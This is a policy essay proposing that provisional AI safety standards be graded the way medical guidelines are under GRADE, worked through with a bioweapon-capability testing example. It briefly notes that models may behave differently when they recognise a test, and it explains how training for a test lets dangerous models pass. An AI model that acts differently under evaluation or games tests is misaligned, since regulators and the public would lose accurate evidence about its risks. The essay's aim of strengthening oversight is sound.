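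In *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* (2025), Nottingham advises lawmakers not to name a standard until some market adoption has proved it viable, since an early mandate gives firms stronger reasons to manipulate the committee. He also doubts that technical experts have the skill or the legitimacy to settle conflicts about social values. He admits that waiting has its own difficulties, because somebody who shares the policy goal has to start the work, and firms that stay away may later claim that they can't implement the result.

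The advice is sound for legal mandates, and the EU did the opposite when it asked for AI standards that did not yet exist. But the advice gives little reason not to publish a standard that remains voluntary. Market adoption also would not show whether the standard protects anyone.

Critics also worry about false assurance. Suppose certification lowers the chance of a harmful failure by 10% in each AI system, but buyers trust the certificate enough to use 20% more systems. The expected number of failures rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), even though the standard works as intended. This happens because buyers overestimate what the certificate means, so a standards body can reduce the problem by stating plainly how little evidence there is.

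An untested standard can also divert effort from safeguards. If a developer's 20 safety researchers spend a quarter of their time on the standard's documents, the developer loses the equivalent of five researchers' work. Casper and colleagues reply that the major developers have already committed publicly to the most burdensome practices on their list. If so, an early standard adds little work for those developers but also changes little about what they do, so most of the benefit has to come from developers that have made no such commitment.

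### How medicine separates certainty from strength

Doctors have to treat patients whatever the state of research, so the people who write their guidelines need a way to give advice while admitting doubt. More than 110 organisations endorse a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), in which an expert panel judges separately how certain the evidence is and how strongly to recommend a treatment.

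The panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that evidence from randomised trials starts as high and evidence from observational studies as low. The panel then considers whether the studies are biased, imprecise, inconsistent with one another or only indirectly relevant to the question, and whether researchers left unwelcome results unpublished.

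A strong recommendation means that all or almost all fully informed people would choose the treatment. A conditional (or weak) recommendation means that most would. The panel chooses between them by weighing the benefits against the harms and burdens and considering what patients value. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness are secondary. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) says that when the certainty of the evidence is low, recommendations will be conditional "under all but special circumstances".

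*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) lists five circumstances in which weak evidence can justify a strong recommendation. In one, the patient's life is in danger and weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps. The World Health Organization (WHO) strongly recommended oseltamivir for avian influenza for this reason, using indirect evidence from seasonal influenza. In another, a treatment has modest benefits and weak evidence suggests it may cause catastrophic harm, so the panel strongly recommends against it. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* explains that in all five, a panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

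*Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence?* (Hanquet, Stefanoff and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that killed 8.7% of the Europeans who caught it in 2011. Experts considered whether hospitals should protect patients' families by giving patients antibiotics, before sending them home, to clear the bacteria from the nose and throat. No study had counted later infections in the families. A few had measured whether patients still carried the bacteria, but with only 14 to 51 people each, so the experts rated the quality of the evidence very low. They still made a strong recommendation because the drug was cheap, did little harm and might prevent a deadly illness.

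For another question, the same experts had moderate-certainty evidence but made some recommendations weak. So a recommendation can be either stronger or weaker than the certainty of its evidence would suggest. The experts found it hardest to agree on antibiotics for children in day care, where the evidence was of low certainty and their home countries had conflicting policies. Hanquet and colleagues suspect that each expert leaned towards their own country's policy. GRADE doesn't remove this influence, but it is easier to spot when a panel writes down its reasons.

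### Grading a test for dangerous capabilities

Suppose a draft standard requires developers to test new models before release for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Such testing is already partly common practice. The EU's code of practice calls for it, and according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let an American government centre evaluate their models before release.

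To grade the requirement as a doctor would, a panel has to compare releasing a model at once with releasing it a few weeks later, after the test and any repairs. The outcome that matters is deaths from attacks, and no study has compared these deaths with and without testing. The available evidence concerns substitute outcomes, such as whether testers can elicit dangerous answers, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The certainty that the requirement would reduce deaths is therefore very low.

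How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what issuing the standard or waiting could cost. Trout and colleagues use $100 billion of direct damage as an example of a catastrophe. Suppose that testing and delay cost society $100 million, that testing catches half of all dangerous models, and that one in ten undetected dangerous models causes such a catastrophe. Testing is then worth its cost if the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 2%, because 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 billion is $100 million. Nobody knows whether the real chance is above 2%.

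A panel that thought a 2% chance of danger quite possible could treat the release of an untested model as the risky treatment in GRADE's fifth situation, because releasing it three weeks sooner has a modest benefit and might contribute to a catastrophe. If the model proved harmless, the panel would regret only a short delay. A sceptic who puts the chance of danger at one in 10,000 would expect $100 million of testing to save only $500,000 and would reject the recommendation. The two sides would at least know that they disagree about the chance of danger.

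The draft standard probably contains more than one testing requirement, and they don't all deserve the same grade. The table gives one set of grades that a panel might reasonably reach.

| Requirement | Certainty that it reduces harm | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the ability before release and report the method and result to a regulator | Very low | Strong, in favour | Short delay; possible catastrophe |
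| Use a particular set of questions with a fixed pass mark | Very low | Conditional, in favour | Makes results comparable, but other tests may find more |
| Remove other safeguards from any model that passes | Very low | Strong, against | Modest saving; possible catastrophe |

A single verdict on the whole text would hide these differences. If the committee published all three requirements in the same firm language, a developer could cite the weakest as confidently as the strongest.

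One criticism of GRADE that matters for AI concerns evidence about how a measure works. *Protocol*, the plan for a review of research on face masks, describes a long dispute between scientists who rely almost entirely on randomised trials and others who also count such evidence. The electric plug supports the second group, because nobody needs a trial to know that a plastic sleeve stops a finger from reaching a live pin. Few AI safeguards are understood that well, so the panel should ask how a safeguard is meant to work and whether anybody has tested each step.

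### Publishing with a date and a reason

Standards bodies can publish something before a standard is finished. The scheme below combines methods that different people use or have proposed separately, and applies them to AI safety standards.

A committee could issue an unproven AI safety standard under an existing provisional label, such as the IETF's Experimental or ISO's Technical Specification, if it also named someone to collect the results and said in advance which results would count as failure.

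The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* calls for panels to state each judgement explicitly, together with the evidence behind it. A standards committee could do the same for each requirement, and write "shall" for strong recommendations and "should" for conditional ones. Many management clauses would need no grade. Chong and colleagues found 18 statements of good practice in Irish medical guidelines that the panels had rightly left ungraded, and a rule that a firm must name the person responsible for safety is similar.

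Bommasani recommends the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists reach agreement by discussion instead of votes. Where they can't agree, they use fixed terms tied to numerical likelihoods, describe the rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments. The IPCC reports about every five years, which would be far too slow for AI, but a standards committee could attach a record of its disagreements to each version of a standard.

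A standard could expire unless its committee renewed it, much as Internet-Drafts do. Its supporters would then have to show that it helps, which ISO's review does not require. A sudden lapse could leave people unprotected, so it would be better to let only the legal presumption expire and keep the text as guidance.

Trout and colleagues want standards writers to update their standards in response to incident trends. NIST (2026) published examples of how to evaluate the impact of AI standards, which a committee could use before publication to plan its data collection. If a clause failed, the committee would give it something like the IETF's Historic label and state the reason.

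Suppose a committee publishes the test for biological weapons in this way, with an 18-month limit, and 20 models pass in that time. Outside experts keep probing the models after release and find the dangerous ability in six of them. The committee withdraws the question set because it wrongly cleared 30% of the models, but keeps the duty to test, which the experts' findings support. Such trials could run during the interim use that the EU's reform proposal would allow.

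### What the scheme would cost

Some public health specialists consider GRADE too demanding. Hanquet and colleagues produced guidance on eight questions in six months, with €20,000, two meetings and close to 500 emails. They saved time by having only one person screen the studies for each question. At the same €2,500 a question, grading the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 would cost €95,000. That is affordable for an international standard, though AI experts would find far fewer studies to grade and would spend more time debating indirect evidence.

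Committees may also grade their recommendations as stronger than the evidence justifies. Chong and colleagues found that 96 of the 151 strong recommendations in eight Irish guidelines rested on low or very low certainty evidence, or on no studies at all. None of the guidelines cited any of GRADE's five situations to justify them. Chong and colleagues could later match most of the ones that had some evidence to one of the five, but readers shouldn't have to do that themselves. Earlier research suggests that panels fear people will ignore conditional recommendations. The fear has some basis, since countries adopt WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones.

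Standards committees would feel the same pressure, and they work by consensus. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* notes that medical guidelines based on consensus typically rest on weaker evidence, and that the strength of their recommendations may not match it. Committees could also easily copy a bad habit described in *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines*, which reports that some panels justify strong recommendations on the grounds that a measure is already widely used and no harm has appeared. That argument would have justified the plug with the bare pins in its first few years. A committee could guard against both problems by having each clause graded by people who did not write it.

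Honest grades have the opposite danger, because opponents of regulation can quote them. If nearly every clause is graded "very low certainty", a company can say that the standard has no scientific basis. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* observes that evidence-based medicine tends to require more evidence to recommend an intervention than to do nothing. For a new drug, doing nothing keeps an untested product away from patients, but for an AI standard it lets an untested product go on sale without the rule. Each evidence statement should therefore also grade the evidence that releasing a model without the safeguard is safe, and that grade will often be very low too.

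A test becomes less informative once passing it gives companies a legal advantage. Suppose that 50 of 100 models are dangerous, and that all the safe models and ten of the dangerous ones pass a test. Of the 60 that pass, 83% are safe. The law then grants a presumption of conformity to any model that passes, and developers train for the test until 40 of the dangerous models pass. Now only 56% of the models that pass are safe, although the test and its pass mark have not changed. A panel that graded the test before the law relied on it would have to grade it again.

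Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many tests meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected a model's general ability. A developer could therefore raise its score without cheating by building a more capable model, which might also be more dangerous. Regulators can make tests harder to game by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Regulators could also attach the legal benefit to running the test and reporting the result, whatever the score. Developers would have less reason to train for the test, but a poor result would need some other consequence, such as an independent review before release.
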